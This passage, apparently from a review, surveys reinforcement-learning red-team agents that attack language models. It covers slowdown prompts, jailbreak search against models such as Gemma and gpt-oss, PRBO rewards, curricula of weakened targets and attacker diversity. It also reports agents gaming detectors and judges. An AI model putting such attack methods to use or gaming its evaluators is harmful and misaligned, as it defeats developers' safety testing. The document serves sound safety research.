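The correlation between predicted and actual length was 0.75 on the prompts used to train the predictor. It fell to 0.56 on new prompts for the same model and was also 0.56 on a different model, so the drop seems to come from the new prompts. A correlation of 0.56 means the prediction accounts for about a third of the variation in length.

That may be enough for GRPO, which depends more on the order of the attempts in a group than on exact lengths. Given two new prompts, the predictor identified the one with the longer answer 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A more serious gap is that Liu, Wang and colleagues left out answers that reached their limit of 16,384 tokens. The agent is meant to produce exactly those answers, so the correlations don't show how well the predictor ranks the strongest prompts.

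The agent can also exploit the surrogate's errors. If the predictor overestimates the answer length for some kind of prompt, the agent will learn to produce that kind. Timing the target directly avoids this problem. One can check for it by running the finished prompts on real targets and counting the tokens, as Liu, Wang and colleagues did on ten models, including commercial ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The table gives the averages across all ten, with the agent's puzzles limited to 256 tokens.

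| Source of the prompts | Average tokens written by the target |
|---|---|
| Short factual questions | 1,158 |
| Everyday reasoning questions with a catch | 4,268 |
| Problems from a 2024 mathematics competition | 11,926 |
| Puzzles from the search agent's base model, before training | 12,201 |
| Puzzles from another untrained generator | 13,904 |
| Puzzles from the trained search agent | 18,759 |

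Liu, Wang and colleagues describe the answers as six to seven times as long as those to ordinary queries, which matches the average of the first two rows. The ratio is 16 relative to factual questions alone but only 1.6 relative to competition mathematics. The trained agent's puzzles drew 54% more tokens than those of its base model. The training worked, but much of the length comes from simply asking a language model for hard puzzles. Answer length also varied widely among the target models, from 2,688 tokens for Kimi-K2 to 30,924 for MiniMax-M2.

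### The effect on other users

Liu, Wang and colleagues then simulated a server that handles one request at a time, in order of arrival. When 10% of requests came from the search agent and answers could be up to about 32,000 tokens long, the agent's requests took 64.3% of the computing time. The server completed 4.28 ordinary requests per minute, down from 8.52.

The attack requests' share of computing time is about what the average lengths would suggest. If one request in ten takes 16 times as long as each of the other nine, it uses 16/(16 + 9), or 64%, of the time. But all the ordinary requests in the simulation were short factual questions. If they had been competition problems, the ratio would have been 1.6 and the share about 15%. The attack therefore adds proportionally less load to a service whose customers already ask hard questions.

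Lowering the limit to about 4,000 tokens cut the attacker's share to 27.4%, but it would also cut off legitimate answers to hard questions. In *Chatter Attack*, Miao, Cao and colleagues (2026) found a similar benefit from limiting answer length on a working server that can process several requests at once. They lengthened answers with a search method that doesn't use reinforcement learning. With 10% hostile requests, the average number of requests in progress rose from 2.2 to 17.4, and the limit brought it down to 6.2.

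### What a long answer shows

A server that can't keep up has failed, regardless of what it answers, but a long answer isn't always a failure of the service. Gu and colleagues note that the same increase in a model's resource use can be harmless in one system and catastrophic in another, depending on spare capacity, time limits and what happens when an answer comes late. They add that a slowdown attack may leave the answer unchanged, and is often designed to do so.

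Length can sometimes reveal a wrong answer. No faithful translation of 50 characters runs to thousands, so the longest Azure translations were almost certainly wrong, although the service gave its results confidence scores above 0.9. The length of the input is a rough guide to how long a translation should be, but not to how long a text continuation or a puzzle solution should be. The version of Llama-2-7B in RL-GOAL's tests was trained only to continue text, which can go on indefinitely, and a hard puzzle may need a great deal of reasoning.

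*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compares models trained to reason at different lengths and finds that accuracy often rises with length up to a point, then levels off or falls. This pattern is an average over many problems, so a tester can't use it to work out how long the answer to a particular puzzle should be. Human judgements of difficulty are little help either. Kumar and colleagues found that three reasoning models used an average of 21,080 tokens on simple Sudoku puzzles but only 8,923 on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

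A reward based on regret would require the length of the shortest reasoning that leads to a correct answer. A tester could estimate this length from another model that solves the same puzzle in fewer tokens. RL-GOAL and ReasoningBomb have no such reference, so their rewards are the same for wasted and necessary effort.

Two studies measured both length and correctness on the same inputs, though neither used reinforcement learning. Kumar and colleagues increased the length of reasoning by up to 46 times while the answers remained correct. Because they searched for inputs that would leave the answers intact, their result shows that a model can be slow without being wrong, but not how often this happens.

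Miao and colleagues optimised for longer responses without trying to preserve the answers, and accuracy often fell. On a small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1, responses to competition-style mathematics problems became 7.5 times as long, and accuracy dropped from 92.5% to 16.4%. On easier school problems, responses became 31.5 times as long, but accuracy fell less, from 99.4% to 70.4%.

Miao and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to answers that reached the length limit before giving a final result. Many of these errors are therefore a consequence of the slowdown, and the model might have answered correctly with a higher limit. Their comparison with other attacks on the competition-style problems also shows that length and accuracy can change separately. One attack left the average length almost unchanged, at 1,318 tokens instead of 1,271, yet accuracy fell to 60.2%. Another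 raised the length to 1,794 tokens, and accuracy stayed at 91.0%. A search that rewarded only length would have ranked the second attack higher and missed most of the wrong answers.

The main results for RL-GOAL and ReasoningBomb don't include correctness, so whether an agent trained to slow a model down also finds inputs that the model answers wrongly is untested. None of these studies reports whether the long answers were more harmful than ordinary ones. A tester who measures true lengths could check both with little extra work, since the target model has already written the answers and somebody only has to grade them. Counting answers that hit the length limit separately would keep the grader from mistaking a slow answer for a wrong one.

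## Experiments that reward judged failures in language models

Counting tokens doesn't show whether an answer is false, cruel or dangerous, so a search for such failures has to base the agent's reward on a judge's verdict. Judges make mistakes, but the more immediate obstacle is that a well-trained target refuses nearly every harmful request, and the agent gets no reward for a refusal.

This was less of a problem when the method was new. Perez and colleagues at DeepMind attacked a 280-billion-parameter chatbot and used a classifier to decide whether its replies were offensive. They first sampled half a million questions from a language model that had not been trained to attack, and 3.7% of the questions drew an offensive reply. After they trained the attacking model with reinforcement learning, more than 40% of its questions did.

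That attacker had a single broad goal. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI first used a language model to propose many separate goals and a rule for judging each one. They then used reinforcement learning to train an attacker to pursue whichever goal it received, with extra reward for attacks unlike its earlier ones. Later search agents for language models often take the goal as part of their input too.

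### When almost every attempt earns nothing

If 3.7% of attempts succeed, a group of 16 attempts has a 45% chance of containing at least one success, so GRPO can often compare successes with failures. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, the chance falls to 1 − 0.9999¹⁶, or about 0.16%, and the agent learns from only about one group in 625.

A frame timer returns a number at every step, but a judge gives two refusals the same score, even if one prompt nearly worked and the other had no chance of working. Researchers call this the sparse-reward problem.

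Some current targets are at least this hard. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse. For each of several requests, an attacker that had not yet had any reinforcement learning made about 5,100 attempts, and none succeeded. A tester can therefore be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,700 of that attacker's prompts for a given request would work. Each training run on a single request has 25,600 attempts, in 400 groups of 64. At a success rate of one in 10,000, an attacker that didn't improve would succeed two or three times per run.

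Such rare failures still matter for a widely used model. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare behaviors* gives the example of a jailbreak that looks harmless because it fails thousands of times in an evaluation, but works once in a million attempts after release.

### Scoring a prompt by how likely the failure is

The agent can learn from failures that never happen if the tester can see the target's probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so a tester can calculate how likely a particular response is without waiting for it. Suppose an unwanted response has a probability of e⁻⁶⁰ after one prompt and e⁻⁴⁰ after another. Nobody would ever see the response in testing with either prompt, but the second makes it nearly 500 million times as likely. If the reward is the logarithm of the probability, the reward rises from −60 to −40.

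Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, used this reward to train agents that take a wanted response and write a prompt to produce it. The agent and its main target were both versions of Llama-3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. Training had three stages:

1. The target answers a large set of ordinary prompts. The agent then learns the task in reverse, by reconstructing each prompt from its answer.
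2. The agent writes several prompts for the same wanted response, and the researchers calculate how likely each one makes it. A method called direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the agent to favour the better prompt in each pair.
3. The researchers repeat the second stage with a penalty for prompts that earlier versions of the agent would have written, so that each new version looks for something else.

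With 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests, the agent succeeded on 42% of the requests after the first stage and 98–100% after the second. A well-known gradient search had reached 56%, but against an older model, so its result is not directly comparable.

For these requests, the desired response was only an opening sentence in which the target model agrees to help. The probability of a fixed sentence is as easy to measure as a frame time, but it is only a proxy for the failure, because a model can write that sentence and then say nothing harmful. Li and colleagues therefore added a judge's verdict to the reward.

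Other failures have no obvious wording to aim for. In one test, with 3,600 cases, the agent had to make the target endorse a common misconception. Li and colleagues trained one model to write a response that would satisfy the judge, and a second to find a prompt that would make the target produce that response. They had first tried using the judge's score directly as the reward, which did significantly worse, probably because the judge saw only the target's most probable response. A prompt that made the misconception somewhat more likely, but not the most likely answer, would not have changed what the judge saw.

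The full method succeeded on 85.2% of the misconceptions, again with 25 tries at each. The first stage alone, before any preference training, had already reached 81.7%. Combining three versions of the agent raised the figure to 93%, but took 75 tries at each misconception.

Li and colleagues also tried the prompts for the 50 harmful requests on other models, all of which are now old. For the first training stage, they compared data from real conversations, which may include attacks that people wrote, with data from synthetic ones.

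| Target | Agent first trained on real conversations | Agent first trained on synthetic conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 98% | 88% |
| GPT-4o, prompt given as a system message | 28% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, prompt given as a user message | 16% | 8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26% | 0% |

The attacks also worked well on a larger model of the same family. Most of the success against OpenAI's and Anthropic's models disappeared with the synthetic conversations, so it may have come from attacks that people had already invented.

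### A lower bound from a more willing model

A target model can give the same dangerous advice in countless ways, and each wording is very unlikely. The tester wants their combined probability but can't list them all. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, addressed this in *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models* (2025) by using a second model that readily shows the unwanted behaviour. The tester takes the second model's responses as examples and calculates how likely the target would be to give them. The resulting reward is called the propensity bound, or PRBO. 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* describes it as a lower bound on how often, and how strongly, a model's responses meet a stated criterion.

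The derivation takes three lines. For a given prompt, let p(y) be the probability that the target gives response y, and let q(y) be the same probability for the second model, known as the proposal. Let S(y) be the judge's score, which is 0 if the response fully shows the behaviour and negative otherwise. With a positive weight λ, the factor e^(λS) is 1 for a full match and close to 0 for a poor one. The quantity of interest is the logarithm of its average over the target's responses:

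log Σ p(y) e^(λS(y)).

Multiplying and dividing by q(y) turns this into an average over the proposal's responses:

log Σ q(y) × [p(y)/q(y)] e^(λS(y)).

The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, a rule known as Jensen's inequality. The quantity is therefore at least

Σ q(y) [λS(y) + log p(y) − log q(y)].

The expression in square brackets is the reward. To compute it, the tester samples one response from the proposal, has the judge score the response, and looks up its probability under both models.

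Suppose the proposal gives one of two responses, each with probability ½, and both show the behaviour. After one prompt, the target gives these responses with probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.0004, so it misbehaves 0.05% of the time. The bound is the average of log(0.0001/0.5) and log(0.0004/0.5), which is −7.82 and corresponds to a probability of 0.04%. If another prompt doubles both target probabilities, the reward rises by log 2, or 0.69. The agent learns that the second prompt is better, although a hundred ordinary attempts with either prompt would probably produce no failures.

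If the proposal favours responses that the target would hardly ever give, the bound can fall far below the true rate, even when the target often misbehaves using different wording.

Transluce later added a version that also samples a response from the target itself. For that response, p and q are the same model, so the reward is just λS. The tester takes the larger of the two rewards and subtracts log 2. The average of two positive numbers is at least half the larger one, so the result is still a lower bound on average. The proposal guides the agent while real failures are rare, and the target's own responses guide it once failures become common.

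### Why the prompts have to be realistic

The bound does not depend on how plausible the prompt is, so an agent could earn the highest reward with a prompt that nearly dictates the response. The developer would learn little from such a prompt. Transluce wanted failures that ordinary people might run into, so it trained its agents to write realistic prompts. According to 3Blue1Brown, the agents found cases in which widely used open-weight models encouraged self-harm after ordinary-seeming messages. The targets included versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek.

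A realistic prompt can still be rare. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk on Transluce's work, Schwettmann acknowledges that these methods don't show how likely such situations are in real use. Transluce is building simulated users to help estimate this, and a company with access to real conversations could measure behaviour in them directly.

Anthropic argues on its Alignment Science Blog that optimised prompts tend to be so specific that nobody is likely to send them in that exact form. Its alternative, abstractive red-teaming, searches for a category of questions instead of individual prompts. The category is described in ordinary language, and many of the target's answers to questions in it break a principle the developer set. A category covers every wording of a question, so its probability in normal use is much easier to estimate than a single prompt's.

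Transluce's follow-up, *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), catalogues more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour found across six open-weight models. A single user message can set off any one of these patterns. The researchers used two kinds of search. One had access to the target's internals and gradually evolved prompts towards a behaviour, while the other generated and tested prompts in bulk. People checked the judge's verdicts over several rounds, and its rubric was corrected wherever the judge disagreed with them.

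Chowdhury and colleagues then sampled many more responses to measure how often each behaviour occurs. Some behaviours appear in nearly every response and others in about 1%. At a rate of 1%, a hundred samples have a 63% chance of showing the behaviour at least once. In such cases, the hard part is finding the prompt, because a tester who has it can confirm the failure just by sampling more responses to it.

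### Training on easier targets first

Burzyński and colleagues dealt with sparse rewards by changing the target. They fine-tuned a copy of it to stop refusing, which gave them a set of adjustments to its weights. They could then apply any fraction α of these adjustments:

weights = original weights + α × adjustments.

At α = 1 the target rarely refuses, and at α = 0 it is the original model. The agent trains against targets with α = 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, in that order. It moves to the next target when the judge's scores for a group of 64 attempts average at least 60 out of 100. This schedule is meant to keep a mix of successes and failures throughout training.

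The harmful requests concerned chemical weapons, explosives and illegal drugs. For each target, Burzyński and colleagues chose four requests on which about 5,100 attempts had all failed, but which the weakened copy answered readily. The second condition matters because no prompt can draw out knowledge that the model doesn't have. An attempt counted as a success only if the judge found that the answer met every criterion. The researchers compared the curriculum with PRBO and with training directly on the original target, using a separate agent for each request and three runs of each method. The table gives the share of single attempts that succeeded against the original target, averaged over the four requests.

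| Target | Direct training | PRBO | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, without reasoning | 0% | 2% | 16% |
| Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4% | 0% | 45% |

The curriculum had the highest average on all twelve combinations of target and request, but its results varied widely. Against Gemma, they ranged from under 1% to 50% depending on the request, and some runs found nothing.

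The steps between targets have to be small enough. With two steps, from 1 to 0.5 to 0, all three runs on a test request reached the original target and then failed there. Five and ten steps both worked. Runs can also get stuck if they move on too early, as one of three did when the threshold was 20 points instead of 60.

PRBO's poor result is surprising, because its reward was designed for this problem. Part of the cause was the search agent, a safety-trained model that often refused to write attack prompts. Many of the PRBO agents were still refusing at the end of training. Burzyński and colleagues investigated this on one explosives request. When they first fine-tuned the agent to stop refusing, one run in three had any success. Making the groups four times as large didn't help.

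One possible cause is the reward formula. In this experiment S ran from −100 to 0, λ was 1.1, and the reward was the larger of the two estimates, so no attempt could earn less than about −110. Refusing earned roughly the same. A genuine attempt earned more only if the original target assigned the proposal's answer a high enough probability. For a perfect answer, log p − log q had to stay above −110, and small differences can add up to more than that over hundreds of words. Many genuine attempts may therefore have earned no more than a refusal.

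The comparison may also understate how well PRBO works. Burzyński and colleagues used their own version, with a different proposal and smaller groups than Transluce's. When they tried 17 settings on a test request, one reached a success rate of 20% and all the others stayed below 1%. Because the method is so sensitive to its settings, more tuning might improve its results, although needing so much tuning is a drawback.

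Burzyński and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-120b on four easier requests, the ones they had chosen as hard for Gemma. Direct training succeeded in 86–91% of attempts on three of them and never on the fourth, while the curriculum reached 71–88% on all four. PRBO almost never succeeded even on these requests, so sparse rewards can't fully explain its failures.

Both the curriculum and this version of PRBO require a modified copy of the target, so a developer can use them but an outsider who can only send messages to a commercial model cannot.

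### Training on many requests at once

PRBO did much better when one agent trained on several requests. Burzyński and colleagues trained agents on eight requests together and tested them on 39 unseen requests of the same general kind. The table gives the agents' average success rates on those 39.

| Target | Direct training | PRBO | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, without reasoning | 7.0% | 60.0% | 44.2% |
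| gpt-oss-120b | 56.4% | 62.8% | 54.3% |

A mixed set of requests can itself act as a curriculum, because an agent that learns from the easy ones may start to succeed on harder ones. This probably helps explain why direct training did so well against gpt-oss-120b, where it slightly outperformed the deliberate curriculum. Against Gemma, however, two of the three direct runs had almost no success.

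These results show that a search agent can learn something that applies to more than one request. It is harder to tell how much the agent learned for gpt-oss-120b, because an attacker without reinforcement learning could already get that model to comply with many of the requests. The fairest measure would be the improvement over that attacker on the same 39 requests. The test requests also resembled the training requests and had the same judge, so testing differed fairly little from training.

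### New goals and a different oracle

In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) wanted an agent that could take a description of any unwanted behaviour and write attacks for it, even if no detector for that behaviour existed during training. They started from Qwen3-8B, an ordinary safety-trained model with 8 billion parameters.

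The goals came from garak, an open-source tool for finding weaknesses in language models. The 15 training goals mostly involved offensive language, such as insults, threats and slurs. The six goals reserved for testing concerned software. They included getting the target to write malware and to recommend code packages that don't exist, which an attacker could later create and fill with harmful code.

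For each goal, a much larger model wrote specific examples, suggestions for the attacker and a rubric for judging success. During training, a judge model applied the rubric to the target's answer. A successful attack earned 1 point, a failed one earned 0, and output with no readable attack lost 0.2. About a third of attempts on the training goals succeeded before any training, so the agent had plenty of successes to learn from.

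Padmakumar and colleagues tested the trained agent against two targets. They used a rubric and a larger judge for the training goals, and garak's detectors for the new goals. These detectors are mostly short programs that look for particular patterns in text.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Training goals, scored by a judge model | 33.9% | 85% |
| New goals, scored by garak's detectors | 20.9% | 29.4% |

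The agent gained 51 percentage points on the goals it had trained on and 8.5 on the new ones. Another version, trained against a different target, reached 37.8% on the new goals. But it had done worse on the validation data, so a tester choosing an agent in advance would have picked the one that reached 29.4%.

Some of what the agent learned carried over to new goals, but it is hard to tell how much because the goals and the oracle changed together. The gain may have been smaller because skill at provoking insults helps little in getting a model to write malware. The agent may also have learned to satisfy judge models in particular, or the detectors may have missed real successes. Scoring the same answers with both a judge and a detector would help separate these explanations.

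Errors in the examples also lowered the averages. For some of the new goals, the larger model changed the goal's meaning when it wrote the examples. The agents then attacked one thing while the detector checked for another, so both the trained and untrained agents scored zero. Longer training may also have hurt performance on new goals. Three passes through the training data gave the best results on the training goals, but success on some new goals peaked earlier.

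Before building the general agent, Padmakumar and colleagues trained agents on one goal at a time, with garak's detector supplying the reward. Success rates usually rose, but the attacks were simpler and the agents more often exploited the detector. In the malware test, for example, the detector checked for code in the answer, so a basic script for monitoring a network counted as a success. When the detector checks only for a fixed pattern, the agent gets no extra reward for finding anything more harmful.

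Padmakumar and colleagues credit the general agent's improvement to its detailed instructions and varied rubrics. The loose detector was probably a larger problem than training on one goal, since the curriculum agents also had a single request each and still obtained answers that met every item on a strict rubric.

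## Studies of repeated, false and missed findings

A search agent can report the same failure repeatedly, collect rewards for failures that never happened, and still miss most of the target's real faults. RELINE showed signs of repetition, since its slow points clustered at the two ends of the lap. Tufano and colleagues corrected their timings to avoid rewarding false findings. Both problems are harder to deal with in language models, because prompts have no coordinates to show when two findings are the same, and a judge's verdicts are harder to check than a timer's measurements.

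### Why training settles on one input

Suppose a search agent can write either of two prompts, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0.8. Its average reward is 0.9 if it writes each half the time and 1 if it writes only the first. An agent that maximises its expected reward will therefore drop the second prompt, although a tester would want to know about both. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak and Perez (2022) call this kind of collapse unavoidable when a language model learns from reward alone.

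An agent can come to repeat one finding even when others earn the same reward. In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) analysed an idealised version of training in which the more common of two equally good outcomes increases its lead. Suppose two prompts always succeed, and the agent writes them 20% and 10% of the time. All its other prompts fail, so the average reward is 0.3 and each success beats it by 0.7. Training strengthens each prompt in proportion to its share multiplied by this margin, which is 0.14 for the first and 0.07 for the second. The agent's preference for the first prompt grows only because it already wrote that prompt more often. The effect weakens as failures become rare, because a success then hardly beats the average.

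The usual safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Let π(x) be the probability that the agent writes prompt x, and π₀(x) the probability that the starting model writes it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(x)/π₀(x)) over the prompts the agent writes, and it is zero if training has changed nothing. The agent maximises its expected reward minus β times this divergence, where β is the penalty weight.

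*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the best policy under this penalty. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one prompt to another gains nothing, which requires

R(x) − β log(π(x)/π₀(x))

to have the same value for every prompt. For two prompts with rewards R₁ and R₂, this rearranges to

odds after training = starting odds × e^((R₁ − R₂)/β).

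If two prompts earn rewards of 1 and 0.8 and start out equally likely, a penalty weight of 0.05 gives odds of e⁴, or about 55 to 1, in favour of the first. A weight of 0.5 gives odds of e^0.4, or about 1.5 to 1, so the agent keeps writing both.

However, the stronger penalty also keeps the agent writing prompts that fail. If one in a thousand of the starting model's prompts earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, a penalty weight of 0.5 raises the success rate only to about 0.7%. A weight of 0.05 raises it to almost 100%, but the agent may then repeat itself.

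Under a pass-or-fail reward, all successful prompts earn the same, so the formula leaves the odds between them unchanged. In theory, the agent should stay as varied as the successful part of its starting model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that it may not, because a real network can't reproduce that ideal mixture exactly. Training only approximates it, and with a small penalty weight, almost any gain in success outweighs a loss of variety. At a weight of 0.005, one extra percentage point of success offsets 0.01/0.005 = 2 units of divergence, which is as much as the agent would add by abandoning all but e⁻², or 14%, of the starting model's successes. The argument is a qualitative prediction, but recent experiments with attackers agree with it.

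RELINE's kart driver starts from random weights, so penalizing it for moving away from its starting model would only keep it driving badly.

### Rewarding new attacks

A tester can also reward variety directly. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*. They gave an attacker extra reward for prompts unlike those it had already written. They compared prompts by the word sequences they shared and by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They also rewarded randomness in the attacker's word choice.

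Against a small model that continued film reviews, the new attacker drew about as many toxic replies as an ordinary one but used much more varied prompts. Against two models trained to follow instructions, it also drew more toxic replies, perhaps because exploring helped it find failures that the ordinary attacker missed. Strengthening the KL penalty instead gave more varied prompts but fewer toxic replies, as the formula predicts.

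Hong and colleagues then tested a chat version of LLaMA2, which had given no toxic replies to an earlier set of test prompts, and found 196 prompts that drew toxic replies. But some of the printed examples look like classifier mistakes. In one, the attacker asked what a child can do for a parent, and LLaMA2 replied that a child cannot do anything for a parent. The classifier gave this odd and wrong answer an 85% probability of being toxic, though few people would call it that.

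The novelty reward also becomes less effective during training. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DiveR-CT*, point out that the reward depends on a prompt's average similarity to all the prompts in the record, which hardly changes once the record is long. If an unusual prompt has an average similarity of 0.2 to 10,000 earlier ones, repeating it ten times raises the average to only 0.201, so the agent still earns nearly the full novelty reward. Zhao and colleagues instead compare each prompt with its nearest neighbours in the record, so the reward drops as soon as a prompt is repeated.

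They also stop rewarding the agent for making a reply more harmful once it passes a set threshold, so the agent gains more by finding something different. RELINE also used a threshold, but did not reward variety. This is easy to fix in a game, because the software can reward the agent only once for each place, as it did within each episode for the planted faults in MsPacman.

### Measuring how much variety disappears

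More randomness in word choice doesn't necessarily produce new kinds of attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues noticed their attackers converging on a few framings and tried two methods that control this randomness. They trained three attackers for 200 steps against GPT-4.1, one with each method and one with neither, then had each write eight attacks for every test request.

| | Neither method | Bonus for randomness | Balanced updates |
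|---|---|---|---|
| Randomness of word choice | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Average embedding distance between attacks | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |

The bonus made the attacks slightly more varied but lowered their success rate by about ten percentage points, and a somewhat larger bonus made the text incoherent. The second method, which balances updates that make word choice more random against those that make it less random, changed little. Bullwinkel and colleagues read the attacks and found that, without either method, the attacker nearly always presented the request as research for a thriller or crime novel. With the bonus, it also used documentaries and training courses as pretexts, which are variations on the same trick.

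An attacker that produces a limited range of attacks can also leave the defender vulnerable to other kinds. In co-training, the attacker and defender take turns learning from each other. After co-training with the larger of two attackers, the defender's failure rate fell from 23.7% to 1.7% on one benchmark, but only from 39.3% to 24.0% on a collection of "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks, which look different from the attacker's prompts. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the attacker's limited range may explain the difference.

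Their comparison did not include an untrained attacker, so it can't show how much variety training removed. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) measured this in three co-training runs with a success-only reward and a KL weight of 0.005. Each run had 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates. To measure variety, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 requests and averaged the embedding distances between attacks for the same request. The success rates in the table are against the original defender.

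| At the final check | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety, relative to the untrained attacker | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| The same, comparing attacks of similar length | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| First-attempt success, before and after training | 4% → 85% | 0% → 58% | 0% → 77% |

Part of the decline in variety comes from length, because attacks grew longer during training and longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings. With length roughly matched, variety falls by about 30% instead of nearly 40%. In two runs, variety rose to as much as 1.66 times its starting level before it fell.

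Tava also sorted the successful attacks into broad families. Across the three runs, fiction and other hypothetical framings grew from 14% of successes in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. But by the end, one run had 79% of its successes in this family, while another had successes spread over four families. So a tester could get some variety back just by training several attackers from different random starts.

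The trained attacker was still the better tester for many purposes. In every run, at least one of its eight attacks succeeded on each of the 26 requests, compared with 15–23% of requests before training. Its methods had become less varied, but it could still attack different requests. Tava decided to stop after seeing that variety was already low in all three runs, which may make the final loss of variety look somewhat larger than it would in a planned comparison.

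### Where the narrowing comes from

An attacker's variety of attacks seems to shrink more slowly when the defender is also learning, probably because the defender keeps making the attacker's preferred attacks less effective. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) froze the defender to test whether variety shrinks because a learning defender blocks all but a few attacks. After 12 updates, the attacker had kept 50% of its original variety against the frozen defender and 89% against the learning one. The faster loss of variety against a fixed target is a problem for ordinary testing, where the target usually stays fixed, as it did for RELINE.

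There was only one run of each kind, and results vary between runs. In the three earlier co-training runs, variety had dropped below 75% by update 10, 11 or 12, so the 89% may be unusually high. But the 50% is lower than any of those runs had reached after 24 updates, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

The records suggest that the success-only reward drives the process. From the first update, successful attacks were more alike than attacks in general. An attack that closely resembled an earlier success was 10–15 percentage points more likely to work than one that resembled an earlier failure. Each update shifts the attacker towards its successes, so the next batch starts from a narrower range. Halving the size of the updates made little difference. The most direct test would have been to change the reward, which Tava did not do.

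Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoFiBreak*, did change the reward. Their attacker earns extra reward for strategies that are rare among its other attempts at the same request, and for differences in persona, framing and format. It gets this extra reward only if the attack works well enough. Otherwise, the attacker could earn it for strange prompts that achieve nothing.

Song and colleagues also found a problem with measuring variety by embeddings, which mostly reflect a prompt's topic. In one test, pairs of prompts with the same request and the same strategy had an average similarity of 0.72. Changing the strategy lowered it only to 0.65, while changing the request lowered it to 0.35. Song and colleagues therefore remove the part of the embedding that identifies the request before they measure distance. Tava avoided much of this problem by comparing only attacks on the same request,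 but we still can't tell from a 37–39% loss in embedding distance how many strategies disappeared.

On three leading commercial and open models, Song and colleagues' attacker found 1.6 to 2 times as many distinct successful strategies as the strongest alternative. They counted strategies using a different list from the one used in training, so the result does not just show that the attacker learned to maximize its training reward. It supports Bullwinkel and colleagues' suggestion that training has to reward variety in strategies instead of words.

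### Rewards for failures that didn't happen

Liu and colleagues, at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, checked some of their early guardrail results by hand and found that the rewards overstated the number of real bypasses. They say this can happen when the service breaks down, the attack leaves out something it was supposed to contain, or the judge credits the wrong violation.

Their judge gives each response a compliance score from 0 to 1, and the attacker's reward is 1 minus that score. Suppose an outage interrupts three of twelve attempts and the guardrail blocks the other nine. If the software counted the outages as successes, each would get an advantage of about 1.41, the same as if those three attempts had really succeeded. The attacker would then learn to repeat whatever it was writing when the service failed.

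Liu and colleagues' rules for such cases are fail-closed, meaning that a broken measurement never counts as a success. The rules cover empty responses and verdicts that the software can't read. Leaving these attempts out of training also avoids a misleading reward of 0, since the attack might have worked if the service had been running.

To test a detector for personal information, the attacker has to write a text that contains a particular name or number in a form the detector overlooks. If the attacker leaves the name or number out, the detector correctly finds nothing, which looks like a successful evasion. The training software therefore gives credit only if the text contains the exact name or number. But this check also rejects valid disguises, such as a name written in unusual Unicode letters that a person can still read.

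Liu and colleagues compared more flexible checks on 800 attacker-written examples. One converts the text to an image, transcribes it and looks for the value. The other two are Opus 4.8, a general language model, and Jev, a model TypeSafe built to return decisions.

| Check | Accepts an attack without the value | Rejects an attack that contains it |
|---|---|---|
| Image transcription | 5.0% | 19.0% |
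| Opus 4.8 | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| Jev | 2.5% | 3.0% |

When real failures are rare, even a small error rate can produce more false findings than real ones. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 attacks leave out the value, and only 10 of the others evade the detector. A check that wrongly accepts 2.5% of the incomplete attacks adds 25 false findings to the 10 real ones. Training can increase the number of false findings if the agent learns which omissions the check accepts.

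The third error is harder to detect because the model may really have done something wrong. Liu and colleagues give the made-up example of an attack meant to obtain a cake recipe that instead gets a reply containing somebody's email address and phone number. The leak may deserve its own report, but it doesn't show that the attack achieved its goal. If the judge rewards it anyway, the agent learns to produce leaks, and they are recorded as the wrong kind of failure.

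The researchers collected 274 cases in which Opus 4.8 had credited a violation but its explanation suggested a mismatch with the attack's goal. One of them reviewed the cases and confirmed that every attack had missed its goal. Jev rejected 223 of the 274, or 81%. This result is encouraging but limited, because a judge that rejected everything would have scored 100%. On a broader set of recorded attacks, Jev accepted only 66.5% of the violations that Opus had credited, and nobody has established how many of the rest were errors by Opus and how many were real violations that Jev missed. The 274 cases also don't show how often Opus makes this error, because the researchers selected them for signs of it.

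Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the alternative judges only on recorded data. They did not retrain the attacker with a better judge, so we don't know whether retraining would have helped the attacker find more real bypasses.

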